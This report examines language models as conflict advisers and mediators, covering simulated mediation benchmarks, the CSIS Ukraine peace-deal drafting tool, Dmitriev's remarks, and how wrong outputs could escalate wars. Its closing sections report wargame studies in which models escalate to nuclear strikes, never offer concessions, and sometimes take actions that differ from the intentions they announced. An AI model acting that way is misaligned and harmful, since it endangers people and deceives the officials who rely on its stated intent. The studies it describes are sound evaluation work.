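The same chatbot can also give quite different answers to the same question, and IFIT collected only one answer per prompt. With the added paragraph, Grok scored 63.5 on Mexico and 15.7 on Syria. Nobody can tell from single answers how much of that gap comes from the scenario, the language or chance.

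Testing free versions made sense, because people in the field are most likely to use them. The results don't apply to the strongest paid models, which an embassy or a UN mission could afford.

IFIT has not scored human mediators on the same scale. Its claim that the chatbots skipped checks any human mediator would consider essential may well be right, but an experienced mediator who had to answer a stranger's message in one concise reply might also score below 50. For the teacher in Darfur, the realistic alternative may be no adviser. A chatbot that scores 47 could be better than that, or it could give someone the confidence to try something they would otherwise have left alone. IFIT advises people to use chatbots for brainstorming at most, compare answers from several, and rely on qualified experts for decisions, which is sensible for those who can reach an expert.

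### Mediating a simulated dispute

Unlike an adviser, who answers one person, a mediator has to follow an argument between several people, decide when to speak and change what the parties will accept. The Habermas Machine experiments used people to judge the model's work, but human judging is slow and expensive. In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with language models and ran 4,800 mediated disputes.

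Software searched the web for real disputes in eight fields, from sales and healthcare to international relations. GPT-5.4 rewrote each one with fictional names, up to four topics and a few possible outcomes per topic. Each party received a private goal, a fallback if the talks failed, and weights showing how important each topic was to it. DeepSeek-V3.2 played all the parties. Yun and colleagues collected 40 disputes, keeping only those that ended in deadlock three times without a mediator.

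The mediator sees the background and the conversation but none of the private information. After each turn it decides whether to speak. When the talks are over, DeepSeek-V3.2 also acts as judge and rates the agreement on each topic from 1 to 5. Yun and colleagues convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and average them to get a consensus score *S*. The main result compares the final score with and without a mediator:

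consensus gain = 100 × (*S* with mediator − *S* without) / (1 − *S* without)

If the parties reach 0.40 on their own and 0.60 with a mediator, the mediator has closed 0.20 of a gap of 0.60, a gain of 33. A negative gain means the parties ended up further apart than they would have without the mediator.

| Mediator | Consensus gain, all disputes | International disputes | Share of turns on which it spoke |
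|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4 | 30.3 | 22.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 33.0 | 22.0 | 22.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.9 | 26.6 | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.7 | 33.8 | 20.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 21.0 | 15.9 | 16.4% |
| Nemotron-3-120B | 20.4 | 17.7 | 14.6% |
| Solar-Pro-3 | 19.9 | 13.4 | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 15.7 | 18.1 | 31.1% |

The best mediator closed about a third of the gap. A gain can consist of small movements on several topics, so this doesn't mean that a third of the disputes ended in agreement. Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B reacted fastest when consensus dropped and spoke most often, but had the two lowest gains. In disputes over sales and similar deals, Qwen3-30B had a gain of −7.9, which means it left the parties worse off than they would have been with no mediator.

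These averages cover the original version of each dispute and 14 variants that each changed a single feature, such as adding a third party, making the parties more emotional or giving them a Korean, American or Chinese cultural profile. On the original versions, GPT-5.4-mini's gain was about 48 and Qwen3-235B's was about 56. Part of these gains may come from selection, because Yun and colleagues picked disputes that had failed without a mediator, and some might have gone better on another attempt even without one.

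The changes to the parties' strategy are the most relevant to war. When Yun and colleagues told the parties to compete by putting their own interests first, every mediator's gain fell, by between 19 and 64 points. An office that chose Qwen3-235B for its excellent results with cooperative parties would have picked the mediator whose gain fell the most, to below zero.

IFIT had found language models too generous as judges, so the one used here needs checking. Two graduate students rated 1,844 short exchanges from the same talks, and the judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Yun and colleagues call the students experts, but they were not professional negotiators. A researcher with training in diplomacy supervised them. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, was also one of the mediators under test, so it rated its own performance too. When Yun and colleagues used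 a different model as judge, the average gain hardly changed (26.5 instead of 25.9) and the mediators' ranking stayed broadly similar.

The choice of models is a larger limitation. The paper describes all eight as frontier models, but the OpenAI and Google entries are the companies' small, cheap versions. The full GPT-5.4 wrote the disputes but did not mediate any. A stronger model might do much better, and no human mediator took part, so nobody knows whether closing a third of the gap in these disputes is a poor result or quite a good one.

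### Finding the moment to step in

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CC-MEDIATION*, tested separately whether models can tell when a mediator should step in. They had GPT-4o-mini write dialogues of about ten turns between people from different countries, such as a Cypriot and a Singaporean who disagree about what makes a good neighbour. Each conversation started harmlessly, and the two speakers began to clash over a difference in values at a randomly chosen turn. Six models then read 158 of these dialogues and named the turn for stepping in. The right answer was always one of six turns, so guessing among them would be right 16.7% of the time.

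| Share of conflict turns identified | Direct answer | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35.8% | 18.9% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 33.3% | 17.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7% | 30.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude-3.5-haiku | 15.7% | 5.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 11.3% | 18.2% |

All six models scored low. Lee and colleagues write that every score was below 33%, but their results put two slightly higher. Five of the six models usually answered too early, mostly choosing one of turns 2 to 4 whatever the dialogue contained. Asking all six to reason step by step made five of them worse.

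The test is strict, because an answer that is one turn off counts as wrong. A good mediator might also step in before the open clash, when the tone starts to change. But the turns most of the models picked contained fewer signs of conflict than the other turns, so these models don't seem to have been detecting conflict in advance.

Hale, Kim and colleagues, in *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*, got a more encouraging result from an easier question. They asked a GPT model only whether to intervene in disputes that people had acted out. It intervened significantly more often when frustration was high and when the talks ended in deadlock. A model may therefore detect that a conversation is going badly without being able to identify exactly where it went wrong.

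Lee and colleagues also had the six models write the mediator's remark at the right turn. They measured its effect on the listener using a theory that describes attitudes to other cultures in six stages, from denying that differences exist to combining several cultures' outlooks. A language model estimated the listener's stage at each later turn, and the main score is the average number of stages gained across those turns. A listener who moves up two stages halfway through the remaining conversation scores about 1.

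Without guidance on the stages, the models scored between 0.68 and 1.44, compared with 1.64 for reference remarks that GPT-4o-mini wrote with that guidance. On a second measure, which also picks up shifts too small to change the listener's stage, they scored only about half as high as the reference remarks. Both measures are based on what the listener says. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a listener may sound more accepting just to save face, and a delegate at peace talks would often have a reason to do so.

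Further training raised three of the models' timing accuracy to between 92% and 98%. The new test dialogues came from the same software as the training ones, so the models may have partly learned how GPT-4o-mini starts an argument. All six original models were small or old by late 2026, so their low scores don't show how well a current model would do, but they are a reason to test one before relying on its timing.

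### Simulated parties and armed ones

The simulated parties in SoCRATES have goals, fallbacks and tempers, but nobody has compared them with people who command troops. Yun and colleagues checked whether the parties became more emotional when instructed to. Crowdworkers read pairs of conversations and picked the more reactive negotiator, and their choice matched the instructions 87% of the time when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the parties. This shows that the model can play an angrier character, but not that real commanders get angry at the same things or calm down for the same reasons.

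A simulated party's priorities also stay fixed throughout the talks, whereas in a war the capture of one town can change what both sides will accept overnight. If a simulated party walks out, the run ends, but an armed group can go back to fighting, or can agree to a truce mainly to rest and resupply. The simulation stops at agreement, so a mediator gets full credit for a deal that one side never meant to keep. It would also get credit for pressuring the weaker side into concessions, since Yun and colleagues measured consensus but not fairness or trust.

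The simulated mediator can't hold private meetings, where a commander might first hint at a concession. The simulation also begins with all parties already in talks, although getting armed groups to talk at all can take years. Every conversation in both studies was in English, so neither tested mediation through translation.

The five international disputes in SoCRATES are the closest cases to war. The eight mediators' average gain in them was 22.2, compared with 41.3 in sales and similar deals. If models struggle to mediate between programs that compete over four topics, there is little reason to expect them to manage a ceasefire negotiation. A high score would be much weaker evidence that they could. People who have taken part in ceasefire talks could play some of the parties instead of programs, and a few professional mediators could take on the same disputes, which would at least allow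 the models' scores to be compared with human results.

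## AI in preparing the negotiations over Ukraine

Language models have come closer to a real negotiation in the war between Russia and Ukraine than in any simulated dispute. A research group in Washington has used them to draft possible peace deals, and one of Russia's envoys has recommended AI for work on diplomatic agreements. In both cases the users favored one side, so they were not in a mediator's position.

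### How the CSIS tool drafts a peace deal

The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tried out its tool in early 2025, around the time of US-Russian talks in Riyadh. CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* explains that the tool draws on the full text of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018, compiled by UCDP, and on 79 articles from major news outlets about possible talks on Ukraine, which the lab collected with Ukrainian researchers.

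The lab loaded the documents into Donovan, a data-analysis platform from Scale AI, and queried them with commercial language models. It used retrieval to add relevant passages to each prompt. If a user asks how a buffer zone might work, a typical retriever turns the question and every passage in the collection into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and the model uses those passages to write an answer.

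According to WBGO's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, an NPR report from 2025, the lab trained a model on the treaties. Retrieval, by contrast, changes only the model's input, so a user can add that morning's news without any training.

Retrieval suits narrow questions better than broad ones. If the software passes on 30 passages, an answer about what 333 agreements have in common really describes those 30, plus whatever the model learned in training. The lab's opening question was a broad one. Its prompts went roughly as follows:

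1. Which terms are common in past peace agreements?
2. What are the main points of the articles about Ukraine?
3. What could obstruct a deal?
4. Write three agreements: a minimalist, a moderate and a comprehensive one.

The lab asked about obstacles before it asked for drafts, to reduce the risk that the model would only confirm what the user already believed. The lab then asked for a fourth draft that was closer to Ukraine's interests.

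| Draft | Territory | Ukraine's security |
|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | Russian forces withdraw from Ukraine; competing claims left open | No guarantees, no outside monitoring |
| Moderate | Russian troops withdraw, but Ukraine doesn't recover all its prewar land | Neutrality, a non-aggression pact, a buffer zone and monitoring |
| Comprehensive | Russia leaves all disputed territory and recognises Ukraine's borders | A mutual defence pact with Russia |
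| Revised for Ukraine | Much like the comprehensive draft | Non-aligned, but free to join NATO later |

Several of these terms are hard to reconcile. In the moderate draft, Russian troops leave Ukrainian territory, yet Ukraine does not regain all of its prewar land, and it is unclear who would hold the rest. CSIS describes the comprehensive draft as including everything in the other two, so Ukraine would be both neutral and obliged to defend Russia. The minimalist draft has few clauses, but it requires a full withdrawal, which would be an enormous concession from Moscow.

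CSIS acknowledges that the first outputs treated territory inconsistently and that it had to adjust its prompts. It also calls the combination of non-alignment and possible NATO membership a slight inconsistency. This inconsistency would be serious for a negotiator, because Ukraine's relationship with NATO is among the main subjects of the dispute and each side could interpret the clause as supporting its own position.

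CSIS has also released an interactive program called Strategic Headwinds. According to WBGO, it uses peace treaties and news about each side's position to find areas of agreement that might lead to a ceasefire.

### What CSIS checked

CSIS informally compared the outputs with research on how wars end and with news of the discussions in Munich and Riyadh. The outputs matched both on the main themes, which were territory, security guarantees, outside monitoring and domestic groups that might sabotage a deal. This is weak evidence, though, because the outputs were based on news articles about the same war and the model had probably been trained on much of the research.

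The comparison turned up one problem with the model's finding that peace agreements had put more emphasis on human rights over time. CSIS points to research showing that this emphasis grew in the 2000s, but that pessimism about including human rights terms has also grown since 2010. A user who relied on the model's finding alone could expect such clauses to be easier to obtain than they are.

24 Канал's *Переговорщик Путина Дмитриев заявил, что консультируется с ИИ по поводу мирного соглашения* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Jared Kushner, an American envoy, said that Russia feared a build-up of forces near its borders and that Ukraine would not accept a deal without proper guarantees. These remarks fit the tool's list of themes, but they are only a loose check on it, because a list by anyone who had followed the news in early 2025 would also have held up.

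CSIS reports no formal test of the drafts. It could have asked diplomats to score them alongside drafts by human experts, without saying who wrote which. It could also have given the same prompts to a model without the documents, to see whether the 333 agreements made any difference. A third test would be to choose a war that ended after the model was trained, give the model only news from before the settlement, and compare its draft with the signed agreement. CSIS does recommend that diplomats and military leaders assess such scenarios before anyone uses them.

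The choice of documents also limits what the tool can show. A clause may be common in agreements that collapsed within a year, so its frequency is weak evidence that it helps peace last. Most wars between 1989 and 2018 were civil wars, and their settlements probably offer useful wording on disarming rebels or sharing ministries but little on whether a country may join a military alliance.

### What Dmitriev said

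Kirill Dmitriev heads Russia's state investment fund and is President Putin's special envoy for economic cooperation with other countries. DW's *Who is Russian Kremlin operative Kirill Dmitriev?* (2025) notes that many people consider him one of the architects of Donald Trump's 28-point peace plan for Ukraine. On 27 November 2026, he told journalists at AI Journey, a conference held by the Russian bank Sberbank, that AI certainly helps prepare for negotiations.

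АПН's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026) quotes Dmitriev at the greatest length. He said that a person can ask AI what an agreement, such as a diplomatic one, would look like, and it will write some ideas. The person could then ask how to make the agreement reflect Russia's position more, present Russia's concerns with better arguments and resolve them. ПРАЙМ's *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026) reports that he added that Russian models could even help prepare a "geopolitical breakthrough". He also said that people must always check the results and can't rely on AI alone.

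None of Dmitriev's quoted remarks mention Ukraine. News outlets made that connection. 24 Канал reported that he analyses drafts of the peace agreement with AI. Фургалец (2026), in *Представитель Путина признался, что привлекает ИИ к работе над мирными соглашениями*, wrote that Dmitriev asks a chatbot to revise a draft in Russia's favour, and credited the Russian outlet Important Stories. This reading is plausible because Dmitriev has been so closely involved in the Ukraine talks. But in the quoted remarks he describes what somebody can do with AI and doesn't say that he has done it with a particular text.

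He didn't name a model either. Life.ru's *Дмитриев допустил использование российских нейросетей на переговорах* (2026) reports that two days earlier he had cited the American chatbot Grok, which had ranked Russia first in the world for available energy resources. АПН therefore considers it unclear whether he had a Russian model in mind at the conference.

Nothing in these reports shows that AI has affected the talks. Delegations from the United States, Ukraine, Russia and the EU had met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, and another four-sided meeting was being prepared. None of the outlets traces a clause in any draft to a language model. Even an outsider who had the drafts would struggle to do so, because a demand that Russia has made for years looks the same whether an aide or a chatbot worded it.

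### Other governments and negotiators

WBGO reports that the US State and Defense departments are experimenting with their own AI systems, that Britain is looking at AI for planning negotiation scenarios, and that researchers in Iran are also interested. The report doesn't connect the governments' experiments with the Ukraine talks. A delegation that used a language model on secret drafts would have little reason to announce it, so Dmitriev may be unusual mainly because he discussed the idea publicly.

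Climate diplomacy provides a more open example. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) reports that negotiators from nine African countries met in Bonn in July 2025 and used AI to organise their priorities and find common ground. These countries were cooperating, whereas enemies in a war have much more to hide from each other. The meeting is therefore a better guide to how allies might prepare a joint position on Ukraine than to how Russia and Ukraine might reach one.

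### The case for using language models

Atalan and colleagues report, from a workshop CSIS held with the Doha Forum, that mediation teams are often small and short of time and secure tools for analysis. Participants felt the most pressure from conflicts with many actors and from scattered information. Mediators must also notice when the range of acceptable terms shifts and predict who might try to wreck a deal.

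Some of the preparation is mostly reading. At half an hour each, the 333 agreements in the CSIS collection would take one person more than four working weeks to read. A retrieval tool can find earlier wording for a buffer zone in minutes, and a lawyer can then check the passages against the originals. Translation is another good use, because talks over Ukraine need texts in at least Ukrainian, Russian and English. A bilingual reader can check a translation by comparing the two versions line by line. A summary is harder to check, because the only sure way to find an omission is to read everything it summarizes.

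Small delegations may gain the most from AI because they lack the treaty lawyers, translators and archives of a large foreign ministry. A local mediation group may have only three people. If the better-staffed side also uses AI, a small team that refuses to use it falls further behind.

Mark Freeman, who heads IFIT, told NPR that mediators often have very little time before a conflict hardens, and that quick framework agreements and limited ceasefires often work better than long, comprehensive talks. AI could make this approach even faster. However, a framework leaves the details for later, and CSIS found its model's output weakest on those details, such as how to monitor a ceasefire and verify compliance. CSIS also cites research that agreements reached without critical parties are less likely to last, so saving time on drafting does not justify excluding Ukraine or Europe from the talks.

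Bruderlein, Gajos and Pan (2024) and their co-authors designed AI tools with 32 experienced frontline humanitarian negotiators, who bargain with armed groups over matters such as access for aid. Tools that helped them put a case in context and explore options, with the risks of each, were more effective than tools that recommended a strategy. The negotiators were surprisingly tolerant of occasional bias and invented facts. That tolerance makes sense for someone who knows the case well and is looking for ideas, but it would be dangerous when drafting a treaty, where one wrong clause could bind a country for decades.

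Benjamin Jensen and Ian Reynolds, who wrote the CSIS report on Ukraine, also wrote the workshop report with a third author. They recommend starting with a narrow pilot of a scenario tool. They have a stake in the idea, but they also report that trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation were central concerns at the workshop.

The AI Negotiation Forum, a gathering of practitioners and researchers, has moved on to what happens once AI is part of everyday work. The theme of its 2027 edition is "From AI Adoption to Workflow Integration", and a 30-question survey of negotiators, mediators and diplomats in October and November 2026 covered how AI was changing their work. One of the Forum's concerns is how AI will affect human judgement and negotiating experience. A junior diplomat learns which words matter partly by drafting clauses and having a superior reject them, and may learn less by correcting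 a chatbot's draft. The survey should give a broader picture than a workshop, but the people who chose to respond are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues are.

### Confidential papers on a company's servers

When a negotiator pastes a draft into an online chatbot, a copy goes to the provider's servers. Depending on the contract and the settings, the provider may keep it, and its staff, a court or a hacker may later see it. The other side never agreed to this, although the draft contains its concessions too.

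A question put to a language model can reveal more than the document submitted with it. If a Ukrainian official asked for a security clause that would still protect the country without NATO membership, anyone who saw the request would learn that Kyiv was considering such a deal, even if the official rejected every answer. The provider's nationality also matters because a Russian official who put a draft into Grok would be sending it to an American company.

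This problem hardly arose in the CSIS experiment, because the lab used signed treaties and published news. But CSIS advises users to supply the latest intelligence and negotiating positions, since a tool based only on old agreements will soon be out of date. This material would make the tool most useful, but losing it would also do a delegation the most harm.

Retrieval creates a further risk for mediators, who hold private notes from both sides. If a mediator's office puts all its notes into one searchable collection, a model drafting a paper for the Russian delegation could retrieve something the Ukrainians said in confidence and include it without identifying the source. Keeping a separate collection for each party would prevent this, but the mediator could then no longer search for overlaps between them, which is one of the most attractive uses of the tool.

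Running a model on the office's own computers keeps the documents in the building, but it requires either expensive hardware or a smaller model. The small models tested on violence in Nigeria and Cameroon made many more mistakes than a negotiator could accept.

### A misstated red line

A red line is a term that a party will not accept, and it often comes with a condition. A Ukrainian delegate might say that Kyiv could discuss neutrality once binding guarantees were in force. If a model shortens this to "Ukraine is open to discussing neutrality", the wording is defensible but omits the condition. A mediator who presented the shorter version to Moscow would be offering a concession that Ukraine never made, and Ukraine might stop speaking frankly.

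Even a low error rate adds up over a long document. If a model summarises each point of a 28-point plan correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance of a summary with no errors is 0.98²⁸, or about 57%. More than four summaries in ten would misstate at least one point, and nothing in the text would mark the error.

A model that relies on news also has to infer each side's red lines from its public statements, in which an opening demand and a final limit can sound the same. Ukraine's internal arguments are easier to follow than Russia's. Stefan Heumann, who directs a digital policy think tank in Berlin, told NPR that AI won't solve the problem of getting intelligence on closed societies such as Russia. A tool like the CSIS one may therefore estimate fairly well where Kyiv would compromise but treat Moscow's official position as fixed.

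Models can also misunderstand diplomatic terms. When the Futures Lab asked one about "deterrence in the Arctic", it wrote about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. That mistake is obvious, but a reader is much more likely to miss a confusion between "neutral" and "non-aligned" in a 40-page draft.

### Drafts that strengthen one side's case

Dmitriev suggested asking a model for a draft that suits Russia better. His question leaves out whether Ukraine would sign the result, and even a good answer may never address that. CSIS similarly requested a version closer to Ukraine's interests. It also warns that, without precise prompting, a model may default to compromises that serve neither Ukraine nor the United States.

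It is legitimate for a delegation to argue its own case, but a good adviser who knows the other side will sometimes warn that a clause has no chance of being accepted. A chatbot might not give that warning unless somebody asks. In the latest tests by IFIT (2026), none of the six chatbots reached the pass mark for conflict advice.

Persuasive drafts written by language models could lead each side to expect too much. In the bargaining theory that CSIS uses, a war can end when both sides prefer a deal to more fighting. Suppose, with invented figures, that two countries are dividing something worth 100. Country A expects to win 55 by fighting on but lose 15 in the process, so it will accept a deal worth 40 or more. Country B expects to win 60 with the same losses, so it will accept 45 or more. Together they need 85, which leaves 15 to bargain over. If the drafts convince each government that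 it could get 10 more by holding out, they need 105 and no deal is possible. CSIS didn't measure whether language models have this effect on negotiators.

A user can ask the model to attack the draft from the other side's position. CSIS asked about obstacles early on, but it doesn't describe asking how Moscow would respond to the version revised for Ukraine. That test would have taken little effort, though a simulated Russian objection is only a guess about what Russia would say.

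A mediator has less freedom than a delegation to work from one party's paper. If a mediator asks a model to improve such a paper, the result may keep that party's order of topics, definitions and assumptions even after the model has softened the demands. Repeating the task from a blank page, or with both papers in alternating order, would at least show how much the starting text affects the result.

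### Suspicion about who wrote a text

The talks over Ukraine involved a dispute about authorship before AI became part of it. In November 2025 Bloomberg published what it presented as a transcript of a call in which Dmitriev and Yuriy Ushakov, an aide to Putin, discussed passing on terms that the Kremlin wanted in a document. NV's *Kremlin dismisses reports it scripted parts of U.S.-backed peace plan* (2025) reports that Dmitriev called the transcript fake.

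AI would make such a dispute harder to settle. If a mediator's proposal contained the same unusual phrases as a Russian paper, Ukraine could reasonably suspect that one came from the other. But two offices might also get similar wording by putting similar questions to the same model. The mediator could offer this explanation whether or not it was true, and would find it difficult to prove even if it was.

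The choice of tool can itself cause suspicion. WBGO reports that the Pentagon funds the Futures Lab's work on AI and diplomacy, although CSIS states that only its general funds paid for the Ukraine report. CSIS also wants the tool to help find positions that serve American, Ukrainian and European interests. That is a legitimate purpose for a Washington think tank, but Russia would have good reason to reject a supposedly neutral text produced with the tool.

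Mediators could tell both sides in advance which model they use and for which tasks, and keep a record of every prompt and draft. The record would help in a dispute only if someone could read it, but it might contain things each party had said in confidence. An auditor both sides trust could inspect it, but two governments at war may find it hard to agree on one. A simpler rule would be to use language models only on papers that both parties have already seen.

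## How a wrong output could escalate a conflict

A wrong output can make a war worse only if several other things happen after it, and most of the evidence is about the first of them. If a model misstates Ukraine's position on neutrality and the mediator notices, the mediator corrects the sentence and the talks go on.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The tool gives a wrong output | Plenty, from tests of forecasts, classifiers and chatbots |
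| The output reaches somebody who can act on it | Some: governments use VIEWS, for example, but rarely say how |
| That person trusts it over other evidence | Experiments, with mixed results |
| They act, or fail to act, because of it | Very little: PRIO can't tell how much difference VIEWS makes to decisions |
| Another party responds with force, or people lose protection | Mostly simulated crises |

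Published accounts of the UN's digital consultations, the CSIS drafting tool and IFIT's tests of chatbots do not attribute any escalation to a language model. This is weak evidence of safety, because ministries seldom explain why they acted, and an official who relied on a chatbot's summary might not mention it even in an internal memo.

Much of the writing on AI and escalation concerns weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) lists miscalculation by machines, accidents, the speed of AI-enabled warfare and the bypassing of human checks as ways AI could destabilise relations between nuclear powers. Early-warning and mediation tools control no weapons, so a wrong output can do harm only through the people who read it.

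### False alarms

If a government receives a language model's forecast that its neighbour will probably attack within a month, it may move troops to the border as a precaution. The neighbour sees the troops but not the forecast, and may send troops of its own. Each side then has real evidence of a threat, even though the forecast was wrong.

In the best-known near miss of this kind, Soviet satellites reported incoming American missiles in September 1983. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to judge the report, and he decided it was false. An official who reads a monthly conflict forecast has days or weeks to ask an embassy what is happening. A false forecast is therefore less likely than a false missile warning to lead to a pre-emptive attack, unless the forecast arrives during a crisis.

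A wrong forecast can also escalate a conflict more slowly, by driving away aid or investment, and this is probably a more common risk. If the forecast risk is high, an aid agency may pull out its foreign staff, and a company may postpone a factory. A militia may then find it easier to recruit the young men who would have worked in the factory. This can happen even if nobody thinks war is certain. An insurer may raise its premiums because the risk seems to have gone from 2% to 10%, and that alone can stop a project.

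### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast is self-fulfilling if people's reactions to it make the event more likely, and self-defeating if they make it less likely. Either effect distorts the forecast's track record.

If a model correctly gives each of 100 districts a 40% chance of violence and nobody reacts, about 40 districts will turn violent. If aid agencies and local mediators act in all 100 and prevent half of the outbreaks, only about 20 will. Someone who reviews the alarms a year later will then count about 80 false ones instead of 60 and conclude that the model overestimated the risk by a factor of two, because the data don't distinguish districts where mediators stopped a massacre from those where nobody had planned one.

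After the review, a funder may stop paying for a system with so many apparent false alarms. Retraining a statistical model on that year's data will also make its next forecasts too low, because the data make the warning signs look less dangerous than they were.

A wrong forecast can look accurate if people's reactions to it make it come true. Suppose a model gives each of 100 districts a 30% chance of violence when the true chance is 10%. Investors and aid workers leave, and their departure raises the chance to 30%. About 30 districts then turn violent instead of about 10, and the model looks well calibrated.

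There is little public evidence about how often either happens with published conflict forecasts. Researchers can score VIEWS and CAST forecasts against later violence, but the scores don't show what would have happened if nobody had seen the forecasts. Håvard Hegre acknowledged this problem when he said that diplomacy could overturn the VIEWS figures for 2026, but his remark doesn't indicate how large the effect is.

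An agency could measure the effect of acting on a warning by comparing districts that fall just above or below its threshold for action. If it lacks the resources to act in all of them, it could choose some at random and compare the results. Withholding help from a district in obvious danger would be indefensible, so this method would only work for doubtful cases. More simply, the agency could record what people did after each warning. A reviewer could then separate the warnings that everyone ignored from those that led to action, though the records wouldn't prove that the action prevented anything.

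If five embassies put the same question to the same chatbot and get similar answers, their governments may treat those answers as independent confirmation of one another and all withdraw staff in the same week.

### Missed onsets

ConflictForecast, a statistical system, can miss most new conflicts in countries that have long been at peace, and GPT-4o missed nearly every escalation in one test. But a miss matters only if somebody would have acted on a correct warning. In Rwanda, a better forecast might have changed nothing. A miss is more dangerous when it leads people to remove existing protection. For example, a peacekeeping mission that has to close one of its three bases may close the one in the district with the lowest forecast risk, and a militia there may start raiding villages because nobody patrols the road any more.

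A language model can present a lack of information as evidence of calm. If a district has lost its only reporter, a model's summary of the news from there may read "no signs of imminent fighting". A table with a blank row for that district would at least prompt an analyst to ask why it was blank.

### Violence blamed on the wrong side

A record can be wrong about which side is to blame because it repeats a false claim, as could have happened with the aircraft shot down over Kuwait. It can also be wrong because a model treats soldiers and rebels differently, as some models did in the tests on Nigeria and Cameroon.

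An error in a research dataset is unlikely to restart a war, because the parties have their own reports from the front. The risk is greater in ceasefire monitoring, where both sides may have agreed to accept the monitors' findings. Suppose monitors log 300 incidents and software attributes 3% of them to the wrong side. If the nine errors are split evenly, each side has four or five false accusations to complain about. If the software wrongly blames the rebels for all nine, their commander has good reason to call the monitors biased, and the government can cite nine apparent violations to justify a reprisal.

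Researchers have measured labeling errors, but not how commanders respond to them. Leaving the attacker unidentified until a person has checked, as ACLED's coders do, would prevent the first step toward escalation. It would also delay the finding, and a party that has just lost soldiers may act before the check is finished.

### The first simulations of models in command

Researchers have run far more experiments on advice that favours force than on the other paths to escalation. In most of these experiments, a language model controls a simulated country and chooses from a list of actions.

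*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in simulations where a single model ran all eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation could send messages and take up to three actions a day from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. A separate model described the consequences. The team ran each of the five models ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

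They sorted the actions into six levels of severity and scored level *x* as 2ˣ − 4. De-escalation therefore scores −2, the status quo 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and a nuclear strike 60. A nation's score for the day is the sum for its actions. These are the results from the neutral start:

| Model | Average score | Violent actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
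| GPT-3.5 | 20.87 | 2.00% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.10 | 5.65% | 7.08% |
| GPT-4 | 9.78 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.79 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.44 | 2.58% | 0.20% |

GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, so its behavior is a poor guide to that of any chatbot an official would use.

The scoring method strongly affects the ranking. Llama 2 Chat has the lowest score, although it sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 took no violent actions but scored more than twice as high, partly because the score adds up actions and GPT-4 took about three times as many. The last two columns are a better guide to which model might start a war.

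All five models escalated at first. Scores were higher at the end than at the start in every group, but most increases were not statistically significant. The largest was GPT-3.5's, from 10.15 to 26.02. This is a rise of 156%, although Rivera and colleagues report it as 256%. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues later found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o.

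These simulations had no human players. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with people by giving the same crisis over Taiwan to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models that simulated such teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9.

The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon pick targets. GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalating the crisis. Describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did.

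### Benchmarks and nuclear crises, 2025–2026

CSIS and the company Scale AI replaced the long simulations with single questions, which are easier to repeat. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 66,473 questions, created by swapping different countries into 400 scenarios. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were among the most restrained. Llama 3.1 8B chose force 26 percentage points more often than the larger Llama model.

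The list of options also affected the recommendations. With only two choices, Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. When the question also offered a threat of force, Gemini mostly chose the threat, which suggests that it recommended force so often in the first version partly because there was no intermediate option.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play rival nuclear leaders in 21 games simulating long crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, but never chose any.

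GPT-5.2 escalated much further and won more often in games with a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against the other models, and the median of its highest moves was 175 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, and the median was 900. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain all of the difference.

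The games also included accidents, in which the software replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and the opponent couldn't tell. Three sides reached all-out nuclear war, and in two of those cases an accident had escalated a less violent choice by GPT-5.2. Of all the simulations, these accidents come closest to testing a false alarm, because one side has to respond to an attack the other never intended.

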